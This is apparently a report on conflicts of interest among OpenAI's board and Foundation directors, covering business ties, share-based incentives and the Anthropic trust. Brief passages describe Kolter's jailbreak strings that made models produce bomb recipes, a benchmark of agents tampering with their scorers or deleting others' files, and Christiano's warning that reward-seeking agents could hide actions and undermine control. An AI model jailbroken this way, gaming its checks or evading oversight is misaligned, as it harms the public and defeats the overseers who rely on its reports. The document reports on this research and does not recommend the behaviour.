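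Section 8 would not have helped them because it does not cover family relationships, and Musk did not launch his AI company, xAI, until 2023. A questionnaire that asked only about jobs and directorships would also have missed the most important fact.

### The business ties of five directors

Many of the ties that Not For Private Gain listed are easy to confirm from the companies themselves, but most of the sums involved are not public.

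**Bret Taylor** launched Sierra, which makes customer-service chatbots for businesses, in February 2024, about three months after he became chair of OpenAI's board. Sierra had raised $110 million by then. It builds its chatbots on OpenAI's models, and the *OpenAI Report Card* notes that Sierra is also an OpenAI "Frontier Partner".

Taylor told Fortune in 2024 that he saw no inherent conflict, because his job at OpenAI was about governance rather than daily operations. He promised to recuse himself whenever OpenAI and Sierra might overlap. He said OpenAI aimed to build artificial general intelligence, while Sierra aimed to make a product for businesses. This distinction was fairly convincing in 2024, but OpenAI now sells a great deal to businesses. Taylor said in July 2026 that the new directors' experience would matter "as OpenAI serves more businesses and people around the world", as Dina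 reported.

His promise therefore covers more decisions than when he made it. It should now include the prices OpenAI charges companies like Sierra, which of them get early access to new models, and whether OpenAI sells its own customer-service product. As chair, he should also let someone else plan the agenda for those items, since the person who sets the agenda can influence a decision without voting on it. OpenAI has not published a record of how often he has stepped aside.

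Taylor is an officer of Sierra and a director of the Group, which could also raise a question under section 8. If the Group had revenue of $10 billion, the 2% exemption would protect him as long as less than $200 million of it came from products that compete with Sierra's.

**Adam D'Angelo** runs Quora, whose Poe app lets people use chatbots from several developers. Not For Private Gain calls Poe a major customer of OpenAI. Poe also competes with OpenAI, since its subscribers may not need to pay for ChatGPT. Section 8 may be more relevant here than at Sierra, because chatbot subscriptions are a core part of OpenAI's business. An exemption would probably depend on how much Quora earns from Poe.

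D'Angelo voted in 2023 to dismiss Altman as chief executive of OpenAI, even though his own company relies on OpenAI. That is good evidence that he is independent of Altman, but much weaker evidence that he would be independent in a decision that would help or hurt Poe.

**David Vélez** of Nubank and **Robin Vince** of BNY run banks that are OpenAI customers, and OpenAI features both banks on its website. These ties could affect decisions about prices for businesses, the handling of customers' data and the withdrawal of models that banks use. They could also affect decisions about models that are good at hacking, though it is hard to say in which direction. Because banks are obvious targets for hackers, a bank's chief executive might want OpenAI to delay such a model or to give his own bank early access. Either preference would be proper, but it could differ from what is best for humanity.

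**Adebayo Ogunlesi's** reported tie is to an investment in the AI industry rather than to a customer. He leads Global Infrastructure Partners, which is owned by the asset manager BlackRock and is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres. BlackRock set up the fund in 2024 with Microsoft and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investor that also owns OpenAI shares. Nvidia and xAI joined in 2025. Through the fund, Ogunlesi has a business relationship with several of OpenAI's investors and suppliers and with one of its rivals, xAI.

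Not For Private Gain does not identify any contract between the fund and OpenAI. If there is none, the fund depends on general demand for data centres. A delay at OpenAI alone might not hurt it much, because other developers could rent the same buildings, but an industry-wide slowdown would hurt it a lot. His tie to the fund therefore matters most when the board discusses how much computing capacity to buy, or whether to support laws that would slow AI development.

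### What the fixed thresholds would catch

The NYSE test is most likely to disqualify directors whose companies have the least revenue. If Sierra had revenue of $200 million, the 2% limit on payments would be $4 million a year, and a company that runs its product on other firms' models could easily spend more than that. Nubank had revenue of about $11.5 billion in 2024 and BNY about $18.6 billion, so their limits would be roughly $230 million and $370 million. Neither bank is likely to pay OpenAI that much.

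This result is sensible because a start-up probably depends on OpenAI's models more than a large bank does. But all four customers would almost certainly pass Nasdaq's test, since its limit for a customer depends on the Group's revenue. With the same ties, Taylor and D'Angelo might therefore fail the fixed thresholds if the Group listed on the NYSE but pass if it listed on Nasdaq.

| Tie | NYSE thresholds | Nasdaq thresholds | Decisions it could affect |
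|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor: runs Sierra | Could fail | Passes | Prices for developers, early access, customer-service products |
| D'Angelo: runs Quora | Could fail | Passes | Prices for developers, ChatGPT features that compete with Poe |
| D'Angelo: Cerebras shares | Passes | Passes | Chip purchases, the loan to Cerebras |
| Vélez: runs Nubank | Very probably passes | Passes | Business prices, data handling, models with hacking skills |
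| Vince: runs BNY | Very probably passes | Passes | The same, and any banking work for OpenAI |
| Ogunlesi: data-centre fund | Probably passes | Probably passes | Computing capacity, policy on the pace of AI |

Ogunlesi probably passes because the thresholds cover payments to a company where the director works or holds a senior position, and a data-centre company owned by a fund is usually a separate business. If OpenAI rents computing from a cloud provider that rents its building from the fund, the link is even less direct. After a listing, Vince could not serve on the Group's audit committee if the Group hired BNY for investment banking or financial advice.

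### The Cerebras contract

D'Angelo's shares in Cerebras are the clearest example of a tie that the thresholds miss. Cerebras makes chips that run AI models quickly. OpenAI agreed in December 2025 to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity from it, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and OpenAI (2026) announced the deal on 14 January 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026) put the deal's value at more than $10 billion. Cerebras (2026) put it at more than $20 billion in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that May. That is almost 40 times Cerebras's 2025 revenue of $510 million.

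OpenAI is also a lender to Cerebras and may become a large shareholder. The Group lent Cerebras $1 billion and received a warrant for up to 33.4 million shares at almost no cost. If OpenAI met all the conditions, the shares would be worth about $6.2 billion at the listing price of $185. *Inside Cerebras' IPO filing* (Axios, 2026) reported that they could amount to 10% of the company and that the loan alone had already secured about a sixth of them. At the listing price, that sixth was worth roughly as much as the loan.

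Russell reported in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties to semiconductor company* (2026) that Cerebras's website lists D'Angelo, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever as investors. The size of D'Angelo's holding is not public, but Altman's 89,373 shares were worth $3.2 million at the end of 2025, or about $36 each, according to Oninvest (2026). An investor with $1 million of shares at that price would have had more than $5 million at the listing price less than five months later. Demand for AI chips explains some of this rise, but an order from OpenAI on this scale must have contributed.

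The warrant is a partial defence for D'Angelo, because it means OpenAI also gains if Cerebras succeeds. But OpenAI would recover only part of any overpayment. If it overpaid by $1 billion and Cerebras's value rose by the same amount, a 10% stake would return only about $100 million of the loss to OpenAI. A director with shares in Cerebras would gain from the higher price without paying any of it.

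The conflict also continued after the contract was signed, and recusal from the original vote would not have covered two later events. In autumn 2026 OpenAI chose Nvidia's chips for a fast version of one of its models, and Cerebras's shares fell 20% in a week, according to Yang's *Cerebras Rises More Than 10%* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. A director with $10 million of Cerebras shares would have lost $2 million because of a technical choice that might never have reached the board. International Business Times' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Called Cerebras a 'Close Partner.' Its Stock Surged* (2026) reported that the shares then rose by as much as 9.5% in a day after Altman's comment.

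#### Who stepped aside

OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly whether D'Angelo or Altman took part in the decision on Cerebras, or whether the Group's board voted on it at all. The Group had seven directors at the time, so the other five could easily have decided without them. There was also a precedent for recusal, since Altman says he stepped aside on Helion. But neither fact shows whether D'Angelo voted or recused himself.

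In late May 2026, EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to investigate the contract. It called the shareholdings "evidence of self-dealing" and said they triggered both OpenAI's conflict policy and section 5233 of California's Corporations Code. That section lets a charity's board approve a deal in which a director has a material financial interest if the board knows about the interest and does not count that director's vote. The deal must also be fair, and the board must find, after a reasonable investigation, that it could not have got a better one with reasonable effort.

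This argument has some problems. Section 5233 is part of the law for charities organised in California, but the Foundation is a Delaware charity and the deal was a commercial one for its subsidiary. A small holding might not be material to a man as wealthy as D'Angelo. The shareholdings alone do not show that anyone hid them or that OpenAI paid too much. OpenAI also had a plausible commercial reason for the deal, which was to make its models respond faster.

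But section 5233 is still a good list of what to look for in the board's records. An attorney general should ask when D'Angelo disclosed his shares and how many he had, whether he received the papers on the deal, which other suppliers OpenAI considered, and when negotiations began. OpenAI signed the contract with Cerebras only about two months after its agreement with Bonta, so his office could reasonably ask whether the two companies were already negotiating during his review and, if so, whether OpenAI told him about the directors' shares.

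### Whether every good candidate is a customer

OpenAI could argue that almost anyone who runs a large technology or finance company will be a customer, so disqualifying customers would deprive the board of most of the people who know how to run a big organisation. Customers also have useful knowledge, because they notice when a model is unreliable or a contract is unfair.

BNY is a good argument against barring customers' executives from the board. The bank is more than 240 years old and could survive a dispute with OpenAI, so it would be unreasonable to treat Vince as if OpenAI were paying his salary. A director's independence depends mainly on how difficult and expensive it would be for their company to switch to another developer's models. A bank that uses a chatbot to summarise documents could probably switch within weeks, but a start-up that built its main product on one developer's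 models might lose customers while it tried.

The argument does not cover D'Angelo's Cerebras shares or Ogunlesi's fund, because neither is a customer relationship. Many capable candidates own no shares in OpenAI's suppliers, and anyone who owns some can sell them.

It also does not explain why one board should have so many customers. Not For Private Gain listed no commercial ties for Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone or Seligman, so OpenAI has recruited experienced people without such ties. It could also consider retired executives, former regulators and academics, although some of them will have ties too.

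Four of the nine Group directors run companies that buy from OpenAI. One such director could easily step aside when necessary, but four stepping aside would change the balance of the board. Suppose the board had to decide whether to withdraw a popular model for a month, and all four stepped aside because their companies used it. The five remaining directors would include Altman, whose vote would then be one in five rather than one in nine. A measure intended to protect the board from customers would therefore give management more power.

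A nominating committee should therefore consider the whole board when it appoints a director whose company is a customer. The first bank chief executive may bring valuable experience and a manageable conflict, but a fourth director whose company buys from OpenAI adds less new experience and makes recusal harder for everyone.

### Questions for a candidate

A standard questionnaire covers jobs, directorships and payments above a threshold. For a seat on OpenAI's board, a nominating committee should ask more specific questions and get documents to support the answers.

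1. What do you and your household own in any company that invests in OpenAI, supplies it, resells its models or competes with it? Include funds, trusts and options, and give the amounts.
2. How much did your company pay OpenAI last year, and how much did OpenAI pay your company?
3. How long would it take your company to replace OpenAI's models, and what would it cost?
4. Does your company get discounts, early access or engineering help that similar customers do not get?
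5. Does any company where you are a director or officer sell something that competes with an OpenAI product, and what are its sales of that product?
6. Do you have a family, romantic or close personal relationship with anyone who runs or owns a large part of a partner or rival?
7. Has anyone outside OpenAI asked you to pass on what you learn as a director, or might anyone expect you to?
8. Did an investor, supplier or customer suggest you for this seat?
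9. If the SSC halted a new model tomorrow, how would that affect your company and your own investments over the next year?
10. Here are the agendas of the last twelve board meetings. For which items would you have had to leave the room?

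## Checking independence from the subsidiary's financial success

Stock exchange rules allow independent directors to own a lot of shares, but OpenAI once had a stricter rule. When it announced a for-profit partnership under the charity's control in March 2019, it let only a minority of the charity's directors hold financial stakes in the partnership at any one time. Directors with stakes could not vote on decisions where the interests of investors and employees might conflict with the mission, such as decisions about payouts to those investors and employees (OpenAI, 2019).

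### How the 2019 rule worked

The charity had eight directors in March 2019, so at most three could have stakes. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever all worked for the partnership. If all three had stakes, the five outsiders could have none. One outsider was Reid Hoffman, whose charitable foundation had invested in the partnership. OpenAI did not explain in its announcement whether this counted as a stake for him. He would not have kept the profits himself, but his foundation would have had more to give away. Every director of the OpenAI Foundation is in a similar position today, because the foundation will have more to give away if the company does well.

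The voting restriction mattered because some of the board's decisions had large financial consequences. According to *Non-profit motives*, a press article from November 2023, the directors were to decide when OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). Microsoft's licence covered only the technology that came before that point, and OpenAI did not intend AGI to earn a financial return. A director with a financial stake would therefore have had a good reason to keep finding that OpenAI had not yet achieved AGI.

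By November 2023 the board had six members, so the 2019 rule allowed at most two to have stakes. Fortune (2023) reported that no director could hold a financial interest in OpenAI, which is stricter than the 2019 rule and probably wrong. When OpenAI announced Altman's dismissal, it said only that the independent directors had no equity, and Brockman disclosed a stake of nearly $30 billion at the 2026 trial. If he and Sutskever both had stakes in 2023, they filled the two permitted places.

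If Brockman and Sutskever both had stakes, only four directors could have voted on a decision that set investors against the mission: the three outsiders and Altman, who owned no equity directly. If the board had treated Altman's dismissal as such a decision, the outsiders could have outvoted him without Sutskever. But the directors gave Altman's lack of candour as their reason, so they probably saw the dismissal as an ordinary decision about a chief executive.

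The rule's main weakness was that it applied only if a matter was found to involve a conflict. OpenAI's announcement did not explain who decided this, and a board that wanted everyone to vote could have found that there was no conflict.

### What replaced the rule

The October 2025 restructuring gave all the Group's investors ordinary stock that rises in value with the company. Not For Private Gain lists twenty commitments from the 2025 agreements. None of them limits how many directors may own that stock or stops directors who own it from voting. The agreements instead require an independent majority on the Group's board, and the mission-only rule restricts what its directors may consider on safety matters.

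The old rule was much easier to check because anyone with a list of the owners could see which directors had a stake, whereas nobody can see what a director considered before she voted. The Group must have a conflict-of-interest policy, which might contain a limit like the one from 2019, but OpenAI has not disclosed the details.

The restructuring was the kind of decision the 2019 rule covered. The charity's board had to agree on the charity's share of the company, and the rest went to investors and employees. At the $500 billion value implied at closing, each percentage point was worth $5 billion. OpenAI says the board approved the terms unanimously and had independent financial advisers, but it doesn't say whether any of the directors who voted had stakes. Aguilar and Bracy object that no independent appraiser confirmed that the charity received fair value. Both accounts could be true,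 since a financial adviser can help a client negotiate without certifying that the price is fair.

### How OpenAI pays its directors

OpenAI's structure page names the Foundation's directors and describes the Foundation's own stake. It does not mention what the Foundation or the Group pays its directors, whether in cash or equity, or which directors own Group shares. In 2023 OpenAI stated that its independent directors had no equity, but that statement is three years old and, of the current outside directors, covers only D'Angelo. A nominating committee should not assume either way whether the others own shares.

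A good place to start is the charity's tax return, Form 990, which lists what the charity and its related organisations paid each director. Cash fees from the Group should appear there, but options and shares that a director does not fully own yet might not. If the Group lists its shares, its prospectus will have to show directors' pay and how many shares each director owns. Until then, an attorney general can ask for this information.

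For independence from the subsidiary's financial success, the form of a director's pay matters more than the amount. A director who receives $400,000 a year in cash is paid the same whether the Group releases a model in March or in September. If she receives it in shares, the release date can change what her pay is worth. A large cash fee might make her afraid of losing her seat, but keeping it depends on the Foundation's decision, not on the stock market.

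### What a delay costs a shareholder

Companies often pay directors in shares to align their incentives with those of stockholders, as Anthropic noted in 2023 when it explained its own governance. But when a company delays a model on safety grounds, its stockholders bear the cost, while most of the people the delay protects own no stock. A director who owns shares therefore has a financial reason to vote against the delay.

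Suppose a director owns $2 million of Group shares. Tests suggest that a profitable new model could help criminals attack hospitals' computers, and the board is considering delaying its release by several months. If the delay cuts the Group's value by 10%, she loses $200,000. That is 5% of her wealth if she has $4 million in total, but only 0.02% if she has $1 billion. The committee therefore needs to know roughly how rich she is as well as how many shares she has.

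It also needs to know when she can sell. If the share price recovers once the model comes out, a director who plans to hold her shares for ten years has lost nothing. But a director does lose money if she hoped to sell soon after a stock-market listing, or if customers left for a competitor during the delay.

Options make the problem worse. Suppose that instead of owning the shares she has the right to buy them for $1.8 million. She could make $200,000 by using that right today, but a 10% fall in the share price would wipe out the whole gain. A list of the shares she owns would not show this exposure.

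#### Whether shares also encourage caution

Shareholders have some reason to be careful, because a disaster would also hurt the share price, but this incentive is much too weak.

Suppose the model might cause a disaster that would make the Group's shares worthless, and the delay would prevent it. The delay costs the director $200,000 for certain. Releasing the model immediately has an expected cost to her of $2 million multiplied by the chance of the disaster.

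| Chance of the disaster | Her average loss if the Group releases now | Her loss if it delays | Cheaper for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $20,000 | $200,000 | Release |
| 5% | $100,000 | $200,000 | Release |
| 10% | $200,000 | $200,000 | No difference |
| 20% | $400,000 | $200,000 | Delay |

If the director considers only her shares, she should prefer an immediate release unless the chance of ruining the Group is above 10%. The public should want a delay at a far lower risk, since a disaster that destroyed the Group could also kill people who never owned a share. The 10% threshold is the same whether she owns $2,000 or $200 million of stock, though a larger holding gives her a stronger reason to care about it.

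Economists call harm to people outside a transaction, such as pollution, an externality. Anthropic argued in 2023 that ordinary corporate governance will protect the public less when a company's externalities are larger. The table supports that argument, because the director loses at most $2 million however many other people the disaster hurts.

None of this shows that she would vote for the release. Plenty of people would give up $200,000 to avoid a small risk of catastrophe, particularly if they were already rich. But a board that calls her independent is wrongly telling the public that she has no serious financial reason to vote for a release like this one.

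### The Foundation's own dependence on the share price

The harder problem would remain even if no director owned shares, because the Foundation's own wealth is mostly Group stock. If that stock is worth close to $200 billion, as Not For Private Gain estimates, a 10% fall in the Group's value would cost the Foundation about $20 billion.

OpenAI regards this link as a strength. On its structure page, it describes the Foundation's resources as directly linked to the Group's long-term value, and says the stake and the warrant could make the Foundation the largest single long-term beneficiary of OpenAI's success. The warrant pays out only after the share price rises more than tenfold, so it adds to the Foundation's rewards if the Group is enormously successful and takes nothing away if the Group fails. This makes a risky strategy look somewhat better to the Foundation than it otherwise would.

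The charity also stood to gain from success under the 2019 structure, but the gains were much more remote. Returns to investors and employees were capped, and everything above the cap belonged to the charity. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their money, so someone who put in $10 million could take out $1 billion before the charity received the excess. Now every rise in the share price immediately makes the charity richer.

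Directors can want the charity to be rich without expecting any money for themselves. They may have promised grants, or take pride in how much the charity gives away. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". This is her opinion, not evidence about any particular director, but $200 billion very likely has some effect on how people think.

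#### Whether more money serves the mission

A director could reply that the money will do good. The Foundation makes grants for curing diseases, helping workers and communities, and "AI resilience", its programme for helping society withstand the risks of AI. She could sincerely believe that a delay would lead to deaths because the charity would have $20 billion less for medical research. She could add that some of the lost money would have protected people from dangerous AI.

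This reply is weakened by the fact that the share price isn't what limits the Foundation's grants. In March 2026 the Foundation said it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year, which is about 0.5% of a $200 billion stake. After a 10% fall in the share price it would still have $180 billion, enough for 180 years at that rate. Not For Private Gain points out that a private foundation would have to spend 5% a year, which would be $10 billion on this stake. If the Foundation spent that much, a 10% fall would cut its grants by $1 billion a year, and the directors would have to consider a real sacrifice, which at present they mostly don't.

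The Foundation cannot easily turn shares in a private company into cash. That is a reason to find buyers or give shares away directly, but it does not make a delay any worse.

The stronger objection is that grants can't replace restraint. Many other donors can pay for medical research, but only the Foundation can appoint the Group's directors, and its SSC can halt a release. If the Foundation lets a dangerous model go ahead to protect its endowment, it gives up a safeguard that no other charity can provide, in exchange for money it may not spend for decades. Its grants might not be able to repair the damage. The Foundation should usually put restraint ahead of funding for grants when the two conflict.

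Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argues that the charity has an enforceable duty to favour the public over investors. But the Foundation is itself an investor, so a director could claim to be serving the public whether she voted to protect the endowment or to delay the model. The mission-only rule is more helpful because it requires the Group's directors to ignore the finances of stockholders, including the Foundation. A Group director who wanted an early release because it would enrich the Foundation would arguably be breaking the rule, but the rule does not bind the same person when she votes as a director of the Foundation.

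#### How the Foundation sees its job

At the trial, a lawyer asked Bret Taylor whether the charity had its own staff for AI safety research. He indicated that it did not, called it a "grantmaking organization" and said the Group was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain cites this as a sign that OpenAI has lost sight of the charity's duty to supervise the company. One answer is weak support for that conclusion, since the question was about research and the Foundation does not do any. Still, if Taylor, who chairs both boards, thinks of the charity mainly as a grantmaker, he is more likely to see a fall in the share price as a failure than as an acceptable tradeoff for safety.

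The charity has recruited people to run its grant programmes, but the coalition found no public evidence that the charity employs anyone to help it oversee the Group.

The directors' interests could also conflict with the charity's in a dispute purely about money. OpenAI has proposed that several AI companies each give the federal government a 5% equity stake. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has not said whether its own contribution would come from new shares or from existing ones, including the Foundation's. Suppose the Foundation's $200 billion is a quarter of the company. If the Group issues new shares, every holder loses 5%, so the Foundation loses $10 billion and the director with $2 million of stock loses $100,000. If the shares all come from the Foundation, it loses $40 billion and she loses nothing. She should not vote on that question, and the 2019 rule would probably have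 stopped her.

Recusal cannot solve the larger problem, because all eleven Foundation directors oversee the same endowment. The Foundation could reduce its dependence by selling shares without affecting its control through the Class N stock. If it sold half its stake and bought a broad mix of other investments, a 10% fall in the Group's value would cost it about $10 billion instead of $20 billion. It would also miss half of its gain from any later rise, so directors who are excited about the Group's prospects will find selling hard to accept.

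### Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and listed its shares in November 2026, separates control from money more cleanly. It is a PBC like the Group, but no charity controls it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors through a special class of shares called Class T stock. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, describes the trust as "intended to operate as an independent body of financially disinterested trustees". Class T stock has no economic rights, so the trust gains nothing when the share price rises.

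When the trust appointed former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke in July 2026, Anthropic said that trustees hold no equity, do not share in its profits, and receive pay only for their time and service. Paul Christiano, now a director of the OpenAI Foundation, was one of the first five trustees in 2023.

*Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reported, citing one unnamed person, that the trustees earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by lawyers who helped to design the trust. Under the final prospectus, they can serve any number of terms, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). A trustee who wants to keep the income therefore has to satisfy the other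 trustees, and a higher share price will not help him keep it.

#### What the no-stake rule misses

A trustee who owns no shares in the company may still hope to work there. In August 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*), though this is not evidence that he favoured the company while he was a trustee. Executives at companies like Anthropic usually receive shares, so a trustee who expects to become an executive has some reason to care about the share price. A waiting period of a year or two between leaving the trust and joining the company would help reduce this incentive.

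Anthropic's descriptions of the no-stake rule also cover only the trustees, not the directors they elect. Those directors serve alongside people who own a great deal of stock. Weinberg and Pau reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive and a director, owned roughly 2% of the company in August 2026. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article, gave $1.5 trillion as the expected valuation before the listing. At that valuation, his stake would have been worth about $30 billion, and a 10% fall would have cost him $3 billion. His sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president and another co-founder, sits on the board committee that nominates directors. According to Zinner, that committee also receives notice before the trustees appoint a new trustee.

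Anthropic's stockholders can overrule its trustees. Morley and colleagues explain that a large enough majority of stockholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and describe this as a safeguard for stockholders. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, that the founders and employees together could do this. At OpenAI, only the Foundation's board can give up the Foundation's Class N stock. The Foundation is therefore harder to overrule than Anthropic's trustees, but it has about $200 billion that depends on the share price, while the trustees have no money at stake.

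Outsiders also had little chance to study the trust's terms before the listing. Four days before Anthropic filed its prospectus, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reported that the company had not disclosed the provisions that govern the trust. Anyone who wants to copy the no-stake rule would first need to know how the trust agreement defines a stake, whether the rule covers a trustee's family, and who can waive it.

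#### Separating the grants from the control

Anthropic said in October 2026 that it would also give money away, by putting 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund. Those shares would be worth about $75 billion at a $1.5 trillion valuation. Kahn notes that the fund is separate from the trust. The fund will have more to give if the share price rises, but the trustees who elect most of the board do not need the money for grants of their own.

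OpenAI could do something similar. The Foundation could keep its Class N stock and transfer most of its ordinary shares to a second charity with different directors. The Foundation's board would then have much less to lose from a delay. The second charity would still want a high share price, but it could not appoint or remove anybody at the Group.

The attorneys general would want to examine such a transfer closely, and the Foundation would still need money for staff and lawyers. The 2025 agreements require the Group to supply people and resources free of charge, but relying on the company it supervises for its budget would give the Foundation a different independence problem. The Foundation could avoid this by selling $2 billion of its shares and buying government bonds with the proceeds. At 4% interest, the bonds would earn $80 million a year regardless of how the Group's shares performed.

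## Weighing independence against technical expertise

A director could have no ties to OpenAI or its partners and still be of little use on the SSC if she lacks technical expertise. Suppose managers tell the committee that a new model refused every request for help with a biological weapon. The directors need to ask how hard the testers tried to trick the model, whether it could distinguish a test from real use, and whether OpenAI has changed it since the tests. A director who doesn't know to ask these questions has to trust the managers she is supposed to supervise.

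People with technical expertise in AI have usually worked for a developer, owned its shares, sold it services or written papers with its staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, notes that many experts own equity in the leading developers and warns that excluding all of them could leave too few people to do the audits. Experts outside the developers may not be independent either. Many of the organisations that assess AI models are small, as Tech Policy Press points out, so they can easily come to depend on the companies whose models they test.

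The Foundation's board has two AI researchers, Kolter and Christiano. They are also the two directors who do not sit on the Group's board, a separation the 2025 agreements require, so no AI researcher has a vote at the Group. Both have ties that a strict test of independence might count against them, and those ties come from the work that makes them useful as directors.

### Zico Kolter and Gray Swan

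Kolter is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, where he became head of the machine learning department in June 2024. He joined OpenAI's board two months later. When OpenAI announced the appointment, it disclosed that he was chief expert at the engineering company Bosch and chief technical advisor at Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI models for weaknesses. It also disclosed that he had been chief data scientist at the software company C3.ai. In an undated online biography that also mentions the SSC, Kolter still lists the roles at Bosch and Gray Swan and describes himself as a co-founder of Gray Swan.

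Kolter's best-known work on safety embarrassed OpenAI. In 2023 he and his colleagues wrote a program to find odd-looking strings of text that, when added to a forbidden request, made a model comply. They found the strings using freely available models, but many also worked on commercial ones. ChatGPT produced insults and bomb recipes, according to The Bradford Era (2024), which quoted Kolter as saying, "You can't rely on companies to do all their own auditing." A director with this experience knows how a model can pass ordinary tests and still be easy to misuse.

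Kolter has some support even among OpenAI's opponents. Nathan Calvin is general counsel of Encode, one of the two organisations behind Not For Private Gain's compliance findings, and OpenAI subpoenaed him during its legal fight with Musk. He told Fortune (2025) that Kolter "seems like a good choice", although his optimism depended partly on whether the committee could hire staff.

#### What Gray Swan does for OpenAI

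*AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gray Swan helps OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind look for weaknesses in their models before release. The company also runs public contests in which people win money for tricking models into breaking their rules. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 in prizes for its October 2026 contest; OpenAI did not. It also runs private contests for developers, sometimes on models without their usual safeguards. Neither the amount OpenAI pays Gray Swan nor the size of Kolter's stake appears to be public.

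This tie gives Kolter no obvious reason to favour early releases. Gray Swan might get more work if the SSC required more outside testing, so his financial interest could even favour caution, at least in the form of such testing. But a testing company needs to stay on good terms with the managers who hire it, and they may be unhappy if its co-founder halts their model.

The conflict is clearest when the SSC considers evidence that Gray Swan produced. Kolter would be judging his own company's work, and if he found it careless, he would be criticizing his colleagues and perhaps reducing the value of his shares. He would have a similar problem if the committee had to recommend Gray Swan or one of its competitors for a contract. Under the charity tax return's test, neither conflict would count against his independence unless insiders owned more than 35% of Gray Swan.

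OpenAI does not appear to have published a rule on when Kolter steps aside, though Taylor made a public promise about Sierra, as Fortune reported in 2024. A simple rule could bar Kolter from decisions about hiring or paying Gray Swan and have another expert assess any results Gray Swan supplies to the SSC.

Kolter could also give up his shares in Gray Swan, which tests AI models. He would know just as much about attacks on AI models if he didn't own part of the company. Dan Hendrycks, another co-founder, announced in July 2024 that he would divest, after critics said that a California AI safety bill he supported could bring Gray Swan business. A nominating committee should separate the ties a director needs to be an expert from those that merely came with the expertise.

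#### The December 2026 ranking

In early December 2026 Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models perform on its safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. An agent might tamper with the program that scores its work, or free up shared storage by deleting a file that another team still needs. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate among 20 models.

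A company co-founded by Kolter, the SSC's chair, has ranked an OpenAI model best. This is worth disclosing, but there is no public evidence that he influenced the result. The ranking also doesn't look like a favour to customers. Google DeepMind is also a customer, yet *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that its Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of the tests.

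Outsiders cannot easily check the result, because Gray Swan writes the tests, runs them and keeps the questions private. It has a good reason for keeping them private, since developers could otherwise train their models on them, but it could let another testing organisation repeat the work in confidence. If OpenAI's managers cite the ranking to the SSC as evidence that a model is safe, Kolter should remind the committee of his tie to Gray Swan and let someone else judge how much weight the ranking deserves.

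### Paul Christiano's ties to OpenAI and the government

From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind those people prefer. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group. One of its teams became independent in 2023 as METR, which now tests OpenAI's models from outside the company.

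Christiano would pass the stock exchanges' employment test because he left OpenAI more than three years ago. He says he owns no OpenAI equity and owned none when he started working for the US government. But he may still have friends at the company, and a director can be reluctant to conclude that methods he helped to invent are failing. On the second point, it is somewhat reassuring that when he joined the board, he warned that training AI agents to seek rewards could lead them to undermine human control and hide what they had done.

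Christiano is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he will recuse himself there from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal from evaluations is important because a director of OpenAI's parent should not judge Anthropic's or Google's models for the government. However, it also means CAISI can't use one of its best-known experts for the work he knows best.

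This recusal protects the government, but OpenAI also needs a rule for Christiano's work on the SSC. The Foundation did not explain in its announcement what he will do if the SSC discusses a dispute between OpenAI and CAISI, or a rival's model that he learned about in confidence as an official. A nominating committee should get written answers from both employers.

#### Why he joined

Christiano wrote that people faced a meaningful risk of permanently losing control of AI in the near future. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, and called these figures subjective beliefs rather than the output of a model. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but he thought OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it acted well. He also wrote that his joining neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's safety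 practices, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify.

New directors rarely write that the company they are helping to supervise is not on track. This one did, which is decent evidence that he was willing to disagree in public when he arrived, though it cannot show how he will vote after two years with the same colleagues.

#### His critics and their answers

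One critic, an AI safety researcher who had been affiliated with OpenAI, argued that ties to the company had led safety researchers, including the critic, to act with less integrity. In the critic's view, AI companies have captured much of the safety field, and someone who joins a company's board gives up the freedom to describe it honestly. Other researchers replied that it makes sense for some thoughtful people to work inside powerful institutions, even though this limits what they can say publicly, while others stay outside and speak freely.

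Critics also complained that he had softened the language of his announcement because he was now a director. Others answered that the announcement was still starker than most of his earlier writing.

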